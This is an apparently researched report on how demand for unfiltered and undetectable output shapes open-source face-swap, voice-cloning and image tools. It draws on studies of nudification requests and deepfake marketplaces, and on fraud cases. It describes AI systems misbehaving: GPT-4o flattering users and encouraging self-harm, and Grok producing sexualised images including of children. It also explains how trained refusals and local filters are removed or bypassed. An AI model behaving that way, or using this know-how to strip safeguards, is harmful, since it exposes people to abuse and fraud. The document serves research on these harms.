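# How demand for undetectable and unrestricted output shapes open-source generative tools

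## How open-source generative tools and their safeguards work

Open-source generative tools create or alter images, video, speech or text, and anyone may read, run, change and republish their code. They include face-swap programs, which put one person's face onto another person in a video, and voice cloners, which read out any text in a particular person's voice. Film-makers, game studios and hobbyists have ordinary uses for them, but other people use them to make deepfakes, which are realistic synthetic pictures, video or audio of real people. The best-documented abuse is non-consensual intimate imagery, which means sexual images of a real person made or shared without their consent. One way to produce it is nudification, the use of AI to turn an ordinary photograph of a person into a sexual one.

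A project usually has a repository, a public page and file store on a hosting platform such as GitHub, Hugging Face or Civitai, which stores and distributes code or models. Anyone can make a copy of a repository, called a fork, and develop it separately. When a platform bans a project or a site closes, the users, files and activity may move elsewhere, which is called displacement.

A generative tool consists of code and a file of weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its output. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and run on their own computer. Open-source code does not always come with open-source weights. *TontaubeV1* (2026) describes a voice cloner for which the code for running it has an open-source licence, but the downloadable weights have a licence that the developers describe as not open source.

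### Swapping a face

*Towards High Fidelity Face Swapping* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines face swapping as transferring the identity of a source face onto a target while keeping the target's pose, expression, lighting and background. The first deepfake code, which a Reddit user released in 2017, did this with an autoencoder, a network made up of an encoder and a decoder. The encoder compresses a picture of a face into a short list of numbers, and the decoder rebuilds the picture from that list. Training adjusts both until the rebuilt picture is as close as possible to the original.

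The face swap uses one encoder and two decoders. The encoder E is trained on pictures of both people, so it learns what faces have in common. One decoder is trained only on the source person and the other only on the target person, so each learns one person's looks. To make the swap, the program passes a frame x of the target person through the encoder and then through the source person's decoder instead of the target's, computing D_source(E(x)). The result is the source person's face with the target person's expression.

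Petrov, Gao and colleagues (2020) built *DeepFaceLab*, the most popular face-swapping program. It needs two videos, one of each person. The program finds and aligns the faces in both, trains on them, then places each generated face back in its frame, matches the skin colour, blends the edges and sharpens the result.

The method's weakness is that every new pair of people needs new training. *FSGAN* (2019) puts the usual requirement at thousands of face images. InsightFace's *The Evolution of Neural Network Face Swapping*, a company's account of its own field, estimates hundreds or thousands of images and hours to days of training. Most of the services that the detection company Deeptrace audited in 2019 needed only about 250 pictures of the target, according to IEEE Spectrum's *World’s First Deepfake Audit Counts Videos and Tools on the Open Web*.

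Later methods need one photograph and no training by the user. A face-recognition network first turns the photograph into an identity vector, a list of numbers that stays much the same across different pictures of one person. A second network uses this vector to redraw the face in the target frame with the new identity. The developers do the most demanding part of the work once for all users, by training this second network in advance on many different people. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* (2025) explains that one such model, SimSwap, learns to keep the likeness through training that compares the identity vector of the output with that of the source photograph and rewards a close match. *One Shot Face Swapping on Megapixels* (2021) calls the older methods subject-specific and the newer ones subject-agnostic.

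People also use the word "open" loosely when describing InSwapper, InsightFace's model of this type. The company calls its basic version, which outputs faces of 128 by 128 pixels, open source, and sells better versions. *Evaluating Deepfake Detectors in the Wild* lists InSwapper as closed source. The disagreement is probably about whether "open" refers to the file a user can run or to everything needed to make it.

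### Cloning a voice

Voice cloning builds on text-to-speech software, which works out how a text should sound, predicts the acoustic features of the speech (rhythm, pitch, timbre) and turns those features into a sound wave. Azzuni and El Saddik (2025), in *Voice Cloning*, distinguish two ways of giving such a system a new voice. In few-shot cloning, someone retrains the system on a recording of the speaker lasting from a few seconds to five minutes. Zero-shot cloning involves no retraining. A speaker encoder summarises a short clip as a set of numbers, which the system uses to imitate the speaker's voice.

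*Qwen3-TTS Technical Report* (Qwen Team, 2026) presents a family of models that clone a voice from three seconds of speech. The team trained them on more than five million hours of recordings in ten languages. The smallest model begins to speak 97 milliseconds after receiving text, which is fast enough for live conversation. The team released the models under the Apache 2.0 licence, which permits commercial use and modification.

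### Fine-tuning and LoRAs

People who download a model can also change it. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller set of examples to improve it at one task or give it a particular style. It can also change which requests the model refuses. An uncensored model is an open-weight model that someone has altered so that it does not refuse requests, or one that users choose because it never refused them.

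Full fine-tuning may adjust every weight in a model, and it produces a file as large as the original. A LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a small add-on file that adds one subject or style to an existing model, such as one person's face. Suppose a layer of the model is a table of weights W₀ with m rows and n columns. LoRA training leaves W₀ unchanged and learns two thin tables, B with m rows and r columns and A with r rows and n columns, where r is a small number. The program then uses W₀ + αBA in place of W₀, and the user sets α to make the effect stronger or weaker. If W₀ is 1,000 by 1,000 and r = 8, LoRA training learns 16,000 numbers instead of a million.

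Complete image models often take up more than 5 gigabytes, while a LoRA typically takes up about 100 megabytes (*LoRAShield*, 2025). Small files are easy to share and reuse through public repositories (*Not All Layers Are Created Equal*, 2026). In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins (2025) found that making a LoRA of a real person can require as few as 20 images and 15 minutes on a consumer-grade computer.

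### The safeguards and where they sit

A safeguard is any part of a tool meant to limit misuse. The simplest is the content filter, a separate check on a model's input or output. *Deep Live Cam*, a program that swaps faces in live video using a single image, has a built-in filter that blocks nudity and graphic material. Voice cloners may instead have consent checks, which vary widely. Of the six commercial products covered in Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, four asked the user only to tick a box or similarly declare the right to clone the voice, according to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025). A fifth, Descript, required the user to read out and record a consent statement. Filters and consent checks are both part of the software surrounding the model.

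A watermark is a mark in the output that shows AI made it. A visible watermark is a logo or caption that any viewer can see, and the program normally adds it at the end. A hidden watermark is a pattern of changes to the pixels or sound that are too slight for people to notice but that matching software can detect. The program may add this pattern as a final step, or the developers may train the model to include it in everything it generates. A trained-in pattern is harder to remove from the tool because it is part of the model's weights. Provenance metadata is information attached to a file that records how someone made it, such as which program they used and when. Because the metadata is attached to the file and is not part of the picture, a new copy of the picture may not include it.

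Trained refusals are the only safeguard here that consists entirely of learned behaviour. Developers train a model on examples until it declines certain requests. This leaves no separate component to delete, but further training can undo the refusals. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), refusals are much easier to remove from open-weight models than from closed ones, whose weights the company keeps private.

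The effectiveness of all these safeguards depends most on who controls the computer. When a model runs on a company's server, users send requests and receive outputs but have no access to the filter. Users who look for a jailbreak, a prompt that gets past the safeguard, often find one, but the company can strengthen the safeguard, ban the account or withdraw the model. When the same software runs at home, the filter is code on the user's own machine. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, call such filters "trivial" to disable for anyone with access to the model. They are slightly more hopeful about safeguards inside the weights, where the realistic aim is to make harmful retraining sufficiently laborious.

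In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, which ran on its own servers, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done that with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month, because nobody can recall the copies people already have. Open weights also let people share modified models. Most users could not retrain a model to stop refusing requests, but they can download one from somebody who has. Casper and colleagues count thousands of such text models.

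When a generative model runs on a server, the operator decides whether it has safeguards. In late December 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, produced thousands of sexualised images of adults and children at users' request. *How to Stop Playing Whack-a-Mole* (Ding, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) recounts that the social network X responded by limiting the chatbot to paying subscribers, and that journalists found free users could still reach the feature by other routes. Developers of open models sometimes leave the decision entirely to others. The *TontaubeV1* developers make users responsible for consent, and the *T5Gemma-TTS Technical Report* (2026) urges whoever builds the voice cloner into a product to consider watermarks and consent checks.

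### Three different demands

Users who complain about safeguards want different things. A maker of celebrity fakes on MrDeepFakes, a site that existed mainly to host non-consensual deepfake pornography from 2018 to 2025, wanted skin, light and movement realistic enough for viewers to enjoy. Timmerman, Mehta and colleagues (2023), in *Studying the Online Deepfake Community*, list forum sections there with names such as "Celebrity Deepfakes" and "Celebrity Photo Fakes", and visitors to those pages knew that the videos were fake. Siddharth Garg, a researcher at New York University, told IEEE Spectrum in 2019 that believing in a face-swap video took voluntary suspension of disbelief, and that people watching pornography were very willing to suspend it. Ding and Suresh (2025) stress in *The Malicious Technical Ecosystem* that images still cause psychological harm, damage reputations and drive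 women offline even when they are plainly fake or marked as fake.

A novelist might draft a murder scene with a language model, only for the model to decline to describe the killing. The novelist may be open about using AI but wants full control, with no filters or refusals.

Fraudsters need output that passes as real. Consumer Reports notes that scammers have already used AI voices to impersonate family members in distress. For the scam to work, the relative who answers must believe the voice, and any software screening the call must fail to detect it.

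Different safeguards obstruct each demand. A watermark is a serious obstacle to the fraudster but only a minor one to the forum member, whose audience already knows the output is fake. A nudity filter stops the forum member but doesn't prevent the fraudster's phone call. Ding and Suresh similarly argue that policies relying on labelling suit fraud and political deception, where the harm depends on people not noticing, but leave sexual deepfakes largely unaddressed. The demands can also overlap, since someone who makes sexual fakes wants both realism and a tool without a filter.

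### What "market" means when the tool is free

Most of these tools are free, so there are no sales figures to measure demand. Researchers instead look at what users choose, ask for and pay for around the tools.

GitHub users can bookmark a project by giving it a star, so the number of stars is a rough measure of interest. Deeptrace's 2019 audit found eight repositories descended from the original Reddit code, and the two most popular had more than 25,000 stars between them. Stars are weak evidence of use, because a curious reader who never runs the program counts as much as a daily user. Downloads are somewhat better evidence. Hawkins counted almost 35,000 downloadable model variants for making deepfakes of identifiable people, with almost 15 million downloads since November 2022, but one person may download many files, or the same file twice.

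Requests are more informative because users describe what they want. On Civitai, users can post "bounties", which describe a wanted image or model and offer a reward in the site's virtual currency, sold at 1,000 units to the dollar. In *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026) collected 4,847 bounties from about the first 14 months of the feature and found that 84.1% had ended in an award. A fifth of the requesters had posted roughly half the requests, so the number of requests can overstate how many people are asking. Donations and tips are less informative because people can pay a developer or creator without saying what they want made next.

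Some paid services also run on free code. Ding and Suresh count more than 200 nudification tools and over 1,700 paid deepfake creation services, and describe the tools as building on open-source models, though that link is uncertain. A year later, Ding and colleagues observed that nudification apps do not disclose which model they use, and knew of no study that had traced the connection. Revenue estimates differ. The Tech Transparency Project, a watchdog group, attributed $117 million in revenue to Google and Apple store apps that can undress people in photographs, while the Indicator, a publication that audited 85 nudification websites, put the nudification economy at over $36 million. Neither figure measures demand for open-source tools specifically.

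These numbers also don't show whether demand drives development. Developers may be building what users request and pay for. Bounties work this way by design, and InsightFace advertises that consumer traffic on its own face-swap service helps it improve quality before selling to businesses. Or the tools may improve regardless of demand, and users follow. The one-photo method points in this direction, since academic researchers developed early versions of it and gave a technical reason, that having to train for each new face was limiting.

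Realism is a poor test of the two explanations because so many people want it. Petrov and colleagues said they built DeepFaceLab for entertainment and to provide better data for deepfake detection, but a forum member making celebrity fakes would have welcomed the same improvements. Filters and watermarks offer a better test because better face swapping does not require deleting a nudity filter. If forks without the filter appear and draw users away from the original, demand becomes a more likely explanation, though a developer may also drop a filter on principle or because it blocks harmless pictures. A request made before the change is much stronger evidence that demand caused it than a request made afterward.

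## What users ask for

People who run an open-source tool at home rarely have to tell anyone what they want from it. Researchers can observe requests only when users submit them elsewhere, such as to an online demo, a paid helper or a forum member with a better computer. The best evidence therefore comes from a few public places, and the type of place affects who uses it.

### Sexual images and missing filters

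For *Unmoderated by Design*, Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) of AI Forensics, a research group that investigates online platforms, published their own image-editing Spaces on Hugging Face. Spaces are free demos that let anyone run a model in a web browser without installing it, and Hugging Face hosts about 1.5 million of them. Nothing in the branding of the researchers' Spaces suggested sexual use, and a notice told users not to submit personal information or material they had no rights to. The Spaces logged the picture and instruction each visitor submitted, then returned a generic error message without generating an image. They recorded no accounts, devices or internet addresses.

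In one week the Spaces collected 1,081 distinct submissions in 33 languages. Gemma 4, an open-weight Google model that reads text and images, classified them, and the researchers checked a subset by hand. It classed 73% as sexual and the rest as everyday editing jobs, such as removing a background or restoring an old picture. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualise a person in the uploaded picture, or about three in five of all submissions. Women made up 95% of the people targeted. Roughly 50 of the sexual requests (6.7%) targeted a minor and would have produced child sexual abuse material if the demo had worked.

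Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they did not advertise their Spaces as nudification tools. It is a reasonable lower bound for Spaces that do, but not for image editing in general. Most large commercial services refuse to undress a photograph, so people who want this have a reason to look for a free, anonymous demo, while people who want to remove a background can do it on their phones. The error message may also have inflated the count, since users whose requests failed could reword them and try again. Without account data, the researchers could not tell how many people made the submissions.

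Most demos on Hugging Face, which the site calls Spaces, have no filter, so visitors seldom need to ask for a tool without one. On 25 June 2026 Bouchaud and Semenzin collected the most-liked Spaces in 14 generative tasks, up to 100 for each, and had a language model read the source code of those that output images or video. Only 3% checked their output for explicit content, and none checked user input. This audit could have missed refusals trained into the models, so they also tested the models behind the most prominent image-editing Spaces. They gave each model an AI-generated picture of a person and a single plain request to undress the person. Seven of the nine complied.

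Hugging Face's policy prohibits sexual content made without explicit consent. An August 2026 update to AI Forensics' summary of *Unmoderated by Design* (2026) described a prototype that automatically tests whether a Space can produce such images. AI Forensics had run it on Hugging Face and found Spaces that could produce them.

Sexual content made up a smaller but growing share of the paid bounties on Civitai. Ghosh and colleagues classed 48% of the 4,847 bounties from October 2023 to January 2025 as "not safe for work" (NSFW). Civitai rates each example image from PG to XXX, and the researchers counted a bounty as NSFW if any of its images was rated R or above, or if its text asked for adult material. The weekly share of NSFW bounties passed half by September 2024 and kept rising. Not all of these bounties were sexual, because the R rating covers graphic violence as well as partial nudity.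 Only 17% of bounties had an image rated XXX. When the researchers ran the same images through OpenAI's moderation system, its labels matched Civitai's on 77% of bounties and were generally more lenient.

Requesters paid little more for adult content than for anything else. The average reward was $6.00 for an adult bounty and $5.30 for the others, a small gap given that rewards in both groups varied by about $10 around the average. Payments totaled roughly $13,800 for adult bounties and $13,500 for the rest. These totals are minimums, because some requesters mentioned in the comments that they had paid extra people privately. Even so, about $27,000 over more than a year is a small sum for a site with some 3 million registered users. The bounties are good evidence of what a few committed people wanted, but not of the size of the market.

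Many requesters wanted a tool rather than a picture. LoRAs accounted for 2,984 of the bounties, while 1,475 were for finished images. A requester can reuse a LoRA in any scene without asking anyone. Ghosh and colleagues read this as demand for steering models towards content the models were not built to produce. Some of that steering has nothing to do with safeguards. Fictional characters were the subject of 30% of all bounties, and a user who wants a model to draw one cartoon character accurately may be filling a gap in what the model learned.

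*Open-Source-AI-Generated Images* (2024), an earlier study of Civitai, covers everything on the site up to 15 December 2023, including 87,042 models and about 2.7 million images. Adult models received 3.32 times as many downloads as other models, 3.22 times as many favourites and 1.92 times as much in tips. If the download and tip ratios both compare averages, adult models earned about 40% less in tips per download than other models, which fits the small price difference in the bounties.

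The extra downloads in the 2024 figures don't prove that users chose a model because it was explicit, since adult models may also have been better made or more heavily promoted. A model's label also doesn't reliably show how people use it. Users made 37% of the adult images by typing explicit requests into models that were not designed for them. The figures also predate May 2025, when Civitai banned models made to recreate real people, following new regulations and pressure from payment processors, according to *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025).

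### Whose likeness people want

Sexual requests don't have to involve a particular person, but when a user does ask for a particular person, the output is useful to them only if it looks like that person.

Recognisable individuals, such as celebrities, appeared in 3.6% of requests in the Hugging Face log, and most of the other requests concerned ordinary-looking people. Bouchaud and Semenzin could not tell how many of those people were real and how many were AI-generated. They also found posts on Hugging Face in which users compared undressing services and scored them on cost, anatomical correctness and "identity retention", meaning how closely the output keeps the original person's face. The scores reflect demand for a faithful likeness, but they don't measure whether a stranger or a detector would take the picture for a real photograph.

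Ghosh and colleagues found 323 bounties on Civitai for images or models of real people, about 7% of the total. Of these, 289 targeted women and 31 targeted men. Actors and actresses were by far the largest group of targets. The most active fifth of requesters posted 56% of these bounties, compared with 49% of adult bounties.

Only 24 of the 323 also fell into the adult category, but that count is probably too low. Ghosh and colleagues sorted the bounties with a language model that would not process very explicit images, so they gave it only the title and description of bounties that Civitai had already rated as adult. The model would have missed any of these requests that identified the target through a picture alone. Requesters also had reason to be discreet, because Civitai displayed a notice on some of these bounties that only work-safe images of real people were allowed. In August 2024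 it banned bounties for real people altogether, though such requests continued to appear afterwards.

In four of the 323 bounties, the requester said the person was themselves or their spouse. One said the example pictures showed his wife, but only after other users had questioned the ethics of his request. Neither Civitai nor the researchers could check these claims, so consensual requests and false claims of consent look the same in the data.

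The largest collection of requests comes from 4chan, an anonymous message board. In *From Celebrities to Anyone*, Cui, Wu and Zhang (2026) collected 3,661 archived threads posted on its Adult Requests board between 27 January and 8 March 2026. Typically, one user posts a photograph of a clothed person and says what they want, and another user with the necessary software posts the result for free. The researchers identified 24,105 synthetic sexual items (15,902 images and 8,203 videos) and concluded that 55.8% of all items, and 60.3% of the videos, depicted people who were not celebrities.

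The researchers counted requests separately. Requests are more useful for studying demand than finished items, which reflect only what somebody was willing to make. There were 16,876 requests, about a fifth of all posts, and 74.75% were for people who were not celebrities. Other users answered 22.6% of all requests, including 25.2% of those for celebrities and 21.7% of the rest. The true rates are probably higher, because the researchers matched requests to results by face recognition, which fails when a face is turned away or unclear.

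To separate celebrities from everyone else, Cui and colleagues used a pair of AI agents to recognise public figures, including influencers with more than 10,000 followers on one platform. The agents were right on 88 of 100 test images. If every error ran in the same direction, the true share could differ by about 12 points, enough to overturn the 55.8% majority among finished items but not the three-quarters majority among requests.

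Cui and colleagues also describe a shift from celebrities towards people in the requesters' own social circles, comparing their 55.8% with 4.7% in earlier work. The comparison is weak because the older figure comes from research centred on sites where celebrities dominated by design, such as MrDeepFakes, which allowed only celebrity targets. Nobody measured the 4chan board in earlier years, so the difference may be between sites rather than years. A target who is not famous may also be a stranger whose photographs the requester found online, rather than an acquaintance.

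However, there is a good technical reason to expect some change. Making a LoRA of a person takes a set of photographs, so people with many public pictures are easier to target. Newer image-to-video models can start from a single photograph. Cui and colleagues found that model choice followed this pattern. SDXL, an open-weight image model with many celebrity LoRAs, accounted for 36.4% of the celebrity images they could trace and 18.2% of the others. For video, the open-weight model Wan accounted for most items in both groups.

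### When the supplier shapes the request

The 4chan data suggest that providers can increase the number of requests. Cui and colleagues identified 61 "active providers", users who posted under a name and shared at least five items. These providers made 4,981 items, a fifth of the total, and the most productive made 780. Active providers started all five of the threads with the most requests, and the number of requests on the board peaked when the top provider opened new threads.

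Cui and colleagues conclude that a visible provider causes people to post requests. Some of the effect may be due to timing, since providers have good reason to open threads when the board is busy. But it also makes sense for requesters to join a thread where they see others getting results, since fewer than a quarter of requests are answered.

Providers also decided which requests to accept. Six of the ten most productive had opened at least one thread with their own rules. Some refused celebrities, some accepted only women of a particular ethnic background, and some favoured requesters who gave the target's name and explained how they knew her. These rules partly explain why three-quarters of requests were for people who are not famous, so the figure is not a pure measure of what requesters wanted.

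Regular posting brought providers recognition, and some used their free work to attract paying customers to private channels on Discord or Telegram. Seventeen of the 61 providers also shared practical advice on making such images, which may turn some requesters into providers. The count of 61 leaves out any provider who never used a name, and 91% of posts on the board were anonymous.

This evidence points to a loop between demand and development, in which available tools prompt requests that might otherwise not have existed. It does not show that the developers of the underlying models took part in it. The providers used what was already available, and the developers of Wan said they had filtered inappropriate content out of its training data.

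### Output that must pass as real

None of these researchers set out to measure demand for undetectable output, and their methods would have missed much of it. Ghosh and colleagues sorted bounties into eight themes, none of which concerned detection. They mention watermark removal only as an example under "miscellaneous", next to logos and T-shirt designs. Cui and colleagues used detection software to decide which 4chan images were synthetic, so they would have excluded any synthetic image that passed both detectors as a real photograph. Most of the items they counted were ones a detector had caught, so their data can't be used to measure how much of the board's output evades detection.

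People who need to deceive someone have little reason to say so on a public site. The evidence about them comes mainly from criminal cases and the sellers who serve them, and most of it concerns live face swaps during video calls.

Some of these swaps are meant to deceive people. In November 2026 US authorities charged three people with impersonating company executives and lawyers in a $129 million scheme that used fake voices and video (Woollacott, 2026, *Three charged after impersonating CEOs and attorneys in $129 million deepfake fraud*). Companies, hospitals and banks were among the alleged victims (Information Age, 2026, *CEO deepfakes used to steal $190 million*). In a fraud that cost US$3.8 million, a fake prime minister of Singapore joined a Zoom call and thanked the victim for his time (Beltran, 2026, *Southeast Asia’s scammers’ new disguise?*).

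In April 2026 the US Department of Justice announced charges against three former senior employees of Telekom Malaysia's US subsidiary over an alleged fraud of more than $20 million, which involved impersonating individuals. Frank on Fraud's *A Deepfake Exit Interview Unraveled Massive Insider Fraud* recounts that when the company's human resources department wanted a video exit interview with an employee who had left years before, the managers allegedly bought an impostor a powerful laptop to run a live face swap. The blog guesses that the program was something like DeepFace Live.

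Other swaps have to pass an identity check, in which a bank or similar business asks a new customer to show a document and then their face on camera. In August 2026, Spanish police arrested a man who had allegedly made 38 attempts to impersonate 30 people to obtain digital certificates that carry legal weight as signatures. SC Media's *Cybercriminal caught after face-changing software glitch exposes identity* (2026) reports that the software failed briefly and showed his real face. The OECD's *AI Deepfake Used for Identity Fraud Uncovered After System Malfunction in Murcia* (2026) records the same case. In Brazil, fraudsters have used victims' photographs and personal data to pass facial checks and open accounts at digital banks, according to Diário do Nordeste's *Conheça golpe com 'deepfake' que burla biometria facial e abre contas falsas* (2026).

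These cases clearly show the need for undetectable output, but they are weak evidence of how common the practice is. A fraud becomes a police case when something goes wrong, like the glitch in Spain, so the cases leave out face swaps that nobody noticed.

Haotian AI is a Chinese-language face-swap program sold on Telegram by its makers. Burgess, Newman and Yang report in *The ultra-realistic AI face swapping platform driving romance scams* that it works with messaging services such as WhatsApp and WeChat, and that its makers have marketed it to "pig butchering" scammers, who win a victim's trust over time before taking their money. The makers claim that users can adjust up to 50 settings, including cheekbone size and eye position. Fraudsters evidently want fine control as well as realism, though not for the same reasons as novelists or artists.

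A reporter for 404 Media's *‘HELLO BOSS’* tested Haotian, a face-swap program, by joining a Microsoft Teams call with someone who used it to wear his face. The likeness held while the other person pinched their cheek, covered their nose and stroked their chin. 404 Media, as quoted in beSpacific's *Inside the Chinese Realtime Deepfake Software Powering Scams Around the World*, found that Haotian had brought its creators more than $4 million and was probably based on open-source face-swap tools. By this account, customers pay mostly for technical support, which lets people with few skills use software that others have already published.

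If that is right, demand for deception reaches open-source projects indirectly. A seller takes free code, makes it reliable and easy to use, and keeps the money, while the original developers may never hear from a scammer. The World Economic Forum's *Unmasking Cybercrime* (2026) fits this account. It covers 17 face-swapping tools discussed on darknet forums, Telegram and social media between July 2024 and April 2025. About 11 were for entertainment and other creative uses, four were for professional work such as visual effects, and two appeared to be for security testing. Only five could swap faces live, and only six preserved fine facial expressions. These details come from the tools' own documentation and websites, not from tests, so the number of usable tools could be lower.

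Scammers also spread the tools among themselves. A researcher who watches their online groups told The Independent that members exchange advice and post recordings of live scams to show off. 404 Media's *The Age of Realtime Deepfake Fraud Is Here* includes an example of such a call, in which an older man uses a deepfaked face to flatter a woman over Skype. Stolen material is sold alongside the software. A UN report quoted by The Record describes markets, increasingly on Telegram, that offer biometric data suitable for deepfake scams.

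The largest figures come from the United Nations, but they cover scams of every kind, most of which may have used no synthetic face or voice. UNODC (2024), the UN's drugs and crime office, estimated that victims in East and Southeast Asia lost between $18 billion and $37 billion to scams in 2023. Its April 2025 report lists AI-generated content as one of several techniques criminal groups have adopted, according to JURIST's *UN says Asia cybercrime syndicates expanding global reach with tech-fueled scams* (2025). A July 2026 UN assessment, covered by Fortune (2026), also describes criminals using AI to steal from victims, and warns of a large rise in AI-generated sexual images of children. None of these figures separates live face swaps from other scams. Voice cloning, which needs only a phone call, may well be more common than live face swaps.

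### Uses that nobody counts

The public requests suggest demand mainly for control and likeness, and the fraud cases suggest demand for deception. Neither shows how most people use open-source tools. A photographer who retouches portraits at home, or a couple who make explicit pictures of themselves for their own use, would have no reason to post a request or appear in police records. No source here counts such people, and abusers can use the same privacy to avoid detection.

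Legitimate requests can be hard to recognise in the data. Bouchaud and Semenzin say they have no objection to pornography as such, and 17% of the sexual requests in their log did not ask to sexualise a person in the uploaded picture. Some of those may have been for invented adults. In the other 83%, a few users might have uploaded a picture of themselves, or one that was already AI-generated. The researchers kept no information about users, so they could not separate these cases from abuse, although it is hard to believe that such cases make up more than a small part of the total.

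The request studies also cover only pictures and video. People who want a language model that won't refuse them, for fiction or other reasons, can usually download one without asking anybody, and they don't appear in any of these counts. Most people on the sites the researchers studied don't appear in them either. Civitai had 12 to 13 million visitors a month by November 2024, but its users posted fewer than 5,000 bounties in the 14 months of data.

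## Forums, project rules and the developers of face-swap software

The requesters on 4chan and Civitai mostly dealt with other users, and nothing in that data shows them in contact with the software's developers. By contrast, the first users and developers of face-swap programs met in the same Reddit forum, and some stayed in touch for years afterwards.

### From Reddit to GitHub

The first deepfake code appeared on Reddit in late 2017, in a forum called r/deepfakes. The forum had over 90,000 members, according to Ding and colleagues, and became known for videos that put celebrities' faces on pornographic performers. Timmerman and colleagues studied 1,256 threads that survive from its roughly two months of activity. About 49% asked for or gave technical help, and 18% discussed or requested particular fakes. They found only 14 posts that offered to pay for a fake.

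Somebody copied the code to GitHub, where other programmers could improve it. An early page for Faceswap describes the project as unofficial and credits the Reddit thread. Reddit banned r/deepfakes on 7 February 2018, and Twitter and Discord also removed deepfake communities. The bans closed the places where people asked for help and shared results, but the code stayed on GitHub.

MrDeepFakes opened eight days after the Reddit ban, with a forum alongside its pornographic videos. From the start of 2020 to August 2021 the forum averaged about 725 posts a month, roughly a tenth of the Reddit forum's busiest month. Interest in sexual deepfakes then rose sharply across the internet, and the site grew with it. By November 2023 it held about 43,000 videos with more than 1.5 billion views, according to *Characterizing the MrDeepFakes Sexual Deepfake Marketplace* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2024). The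 Reddit ban seems to have reduced activity for about three years without ending it, although this compares forum posts with video views.

The ban also brought together people with different aims. On MrDeepFakes, 42% of threads were about technical matters, and many of these would have been acceptable on any site, but 98.5% of the requests for content were for sexual material. Some members wanted to learn face swapping for film work and had few other places to ask. Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers, had only 15 questions about DeepFaceLab, and only six had answers. Timmerman and colleagues argue that removing the whole community at once sent such people to a site built around pornography, and they recommend separate, moderated places to learn.

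### Two projects and where they sent their users

FaceSwap's developers tried to separate the software from its origins. An early version of its page had the heading "Faceswap is not porn", which a later version replaced with "FaceSwap has ethical uses". They also state there that the program is not for inappropriate content, for swapping faces without consent or for hiding that a swap took place. Packt's *A manifesto for the ethical use of deepfakes*, part of a book on the program, applies the same list to deepfakes in general. The developers would not discuss sexual content with users, and members of MrDeepFakes gave this as a reason to prefer DeepFaceLab.

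DeepFaceLab's developers sent users to MrDeepFakes for help. Their GitHub page listed the site as "the biggest NSFW English community", and Timmerman and colleagues counted eight links to it. The developers also ran Discord and Telegram groups. Of 30 YouTube deepfake tutorials that Timmerman and colleagues sampled, 17 linked to DeepFaceLab or its live version, and videos that linked to or mentioned these programs had 87% of the sample's views. A beginner with no interest in pornography could easily reach the forum through these links. VICE's *It Takes 2 Clicks to Get From ‘Deep Tom Cruise’ to Vile* (2022) traces the same route, starting from the YouTube channel of Chris Umé, a visual effects artist known for a viral Tom Cruise deepfake.

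The link gave DeepFaceLab's users direct access to its developers. Its main developer, who uses the name Ivan Perov, posted on the forum, as did Nikolay Chervoniy, who maintained a version that runs on Google's computers. Kunlin Liu, a researcher who worked on the DeepFaceLab paper, told VICE that he had credited the forum's operator as a contributor for running a huge forum about the program.

The effect of this contact on the software is less clear. Forum members said DeepFaceLab was much better than FaceSwap at handling partly covered faces, which are common in pornographic scenes but also occur in ordinary film, such as when an actor raises a hand. The forum's needs may plausibly have influenced the code, but no source links this improvement to a forum request.

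The effect on tutorials is much clearer. DeepFaceLab is difficult to use, and its developers warn on the project's page that there is no "make everything ok" button. By late 2023 the main guide on MrDeepFakes had 2 million views and 855 replies. When VICE asked why the project still linked to the forum, Chervoniy said that it had the most complete guide, built up over years, and that removing the link would throw this away. The link brought visitors to the forum, and the developers did not have to write the instructions themselves.

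DeepFaceLab's developers also encouraged users to collect facesets, the sets of pictures of one person's face used as training data, and an early DeepFaceLab page linked to the forum section for sharing celebrity facesets. Timmerman and colleagues found facesets of 455 people in that section, about two-thirds of them women. Members asked for money in only two of the 711 threads that Han and colleagues classed as sharing facesets. New facesets were much harder to get, as only 8% of members' 326 requests for them led to a download link. The free collection therefore made some famous people much easier to fake than anyone else. FaceSwap's rules kept requests for facesets out of its own channels, but did not prevent its users from downloading them from MrDeepFakes.

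Both projects asked for donations. The early DeepFaceLab page gave "next DeepFacelab update" as the goal, which tied the money to development. A March 2020 copy of the page lists five donations made within a week, ranging from $10 to $300 and totalling $580. One $200 donor appears as "VFXChris Ume", so at least some of the money probably came from visual effects work. FaceSwap took donations through Patreon and PayPal despite its rules on sexual content. Neither project's page gives a total, so it isn't possible to tell which approach earned more.

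### Why one project's leaders rejected filters and watermarks

For *Limits and Possibilities for "Ethical AI" in Open Source*, Widder, Nafus and colleagues (2022) interviewed 11 members of a face-swap project about how they thought about misuse. The project, which the paper does not name, also grew out of the Reddit code and had rules much like FaceSwap's. The interviewees wrote the code, moderated the project's channels, helped users or made deepfakes themselves. All were men, mostly from the United States and Europe, with a median of two years in the project. The project had already taken a public stand on ethics, and its leaders helped write the invitation, so the interviewees are probably some of the more conscientious people in face-swap development.

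Most of the project leaders' reasoning started from "Freedom 0", the free software movement's principle that anyone may run a program for any purpose. The project used the GNU General Public License (GPL), which legally gives users that freedom and requires anyone who publishes a modified version to use the same license. The leaders felt this left them almost no control over how people used the software. One contributor said closing the code would mean rewriting everything from scratch, and a moderator thought it would "kill the project" by cutting off volunteers' ideas and free work.

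Many interviewees also thought that stopping would achieve nothing, because the original code was everywhere and users could switch to a competing program. One leader said this when discussing the project's likely use in an attempt to influence an election, and added that the technology would have arrived without him. Others described the program as a neutral tool and compared its developers to paint manufacturers or the makers of Photoshop, who they said don't get blamed for offensive pictures.

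The leaders had discussed adding a filter to recognise and block pornographic images, and a visible or hidden watermark on the output. They rejected both, mainly because anyone can remove a safeguard from open-source code. One leader also expected a filter to drive users to a fork without the project's rules. Some interviewees also objected on moral grounds, because they thought forcing restrictions on people would invade their computers.

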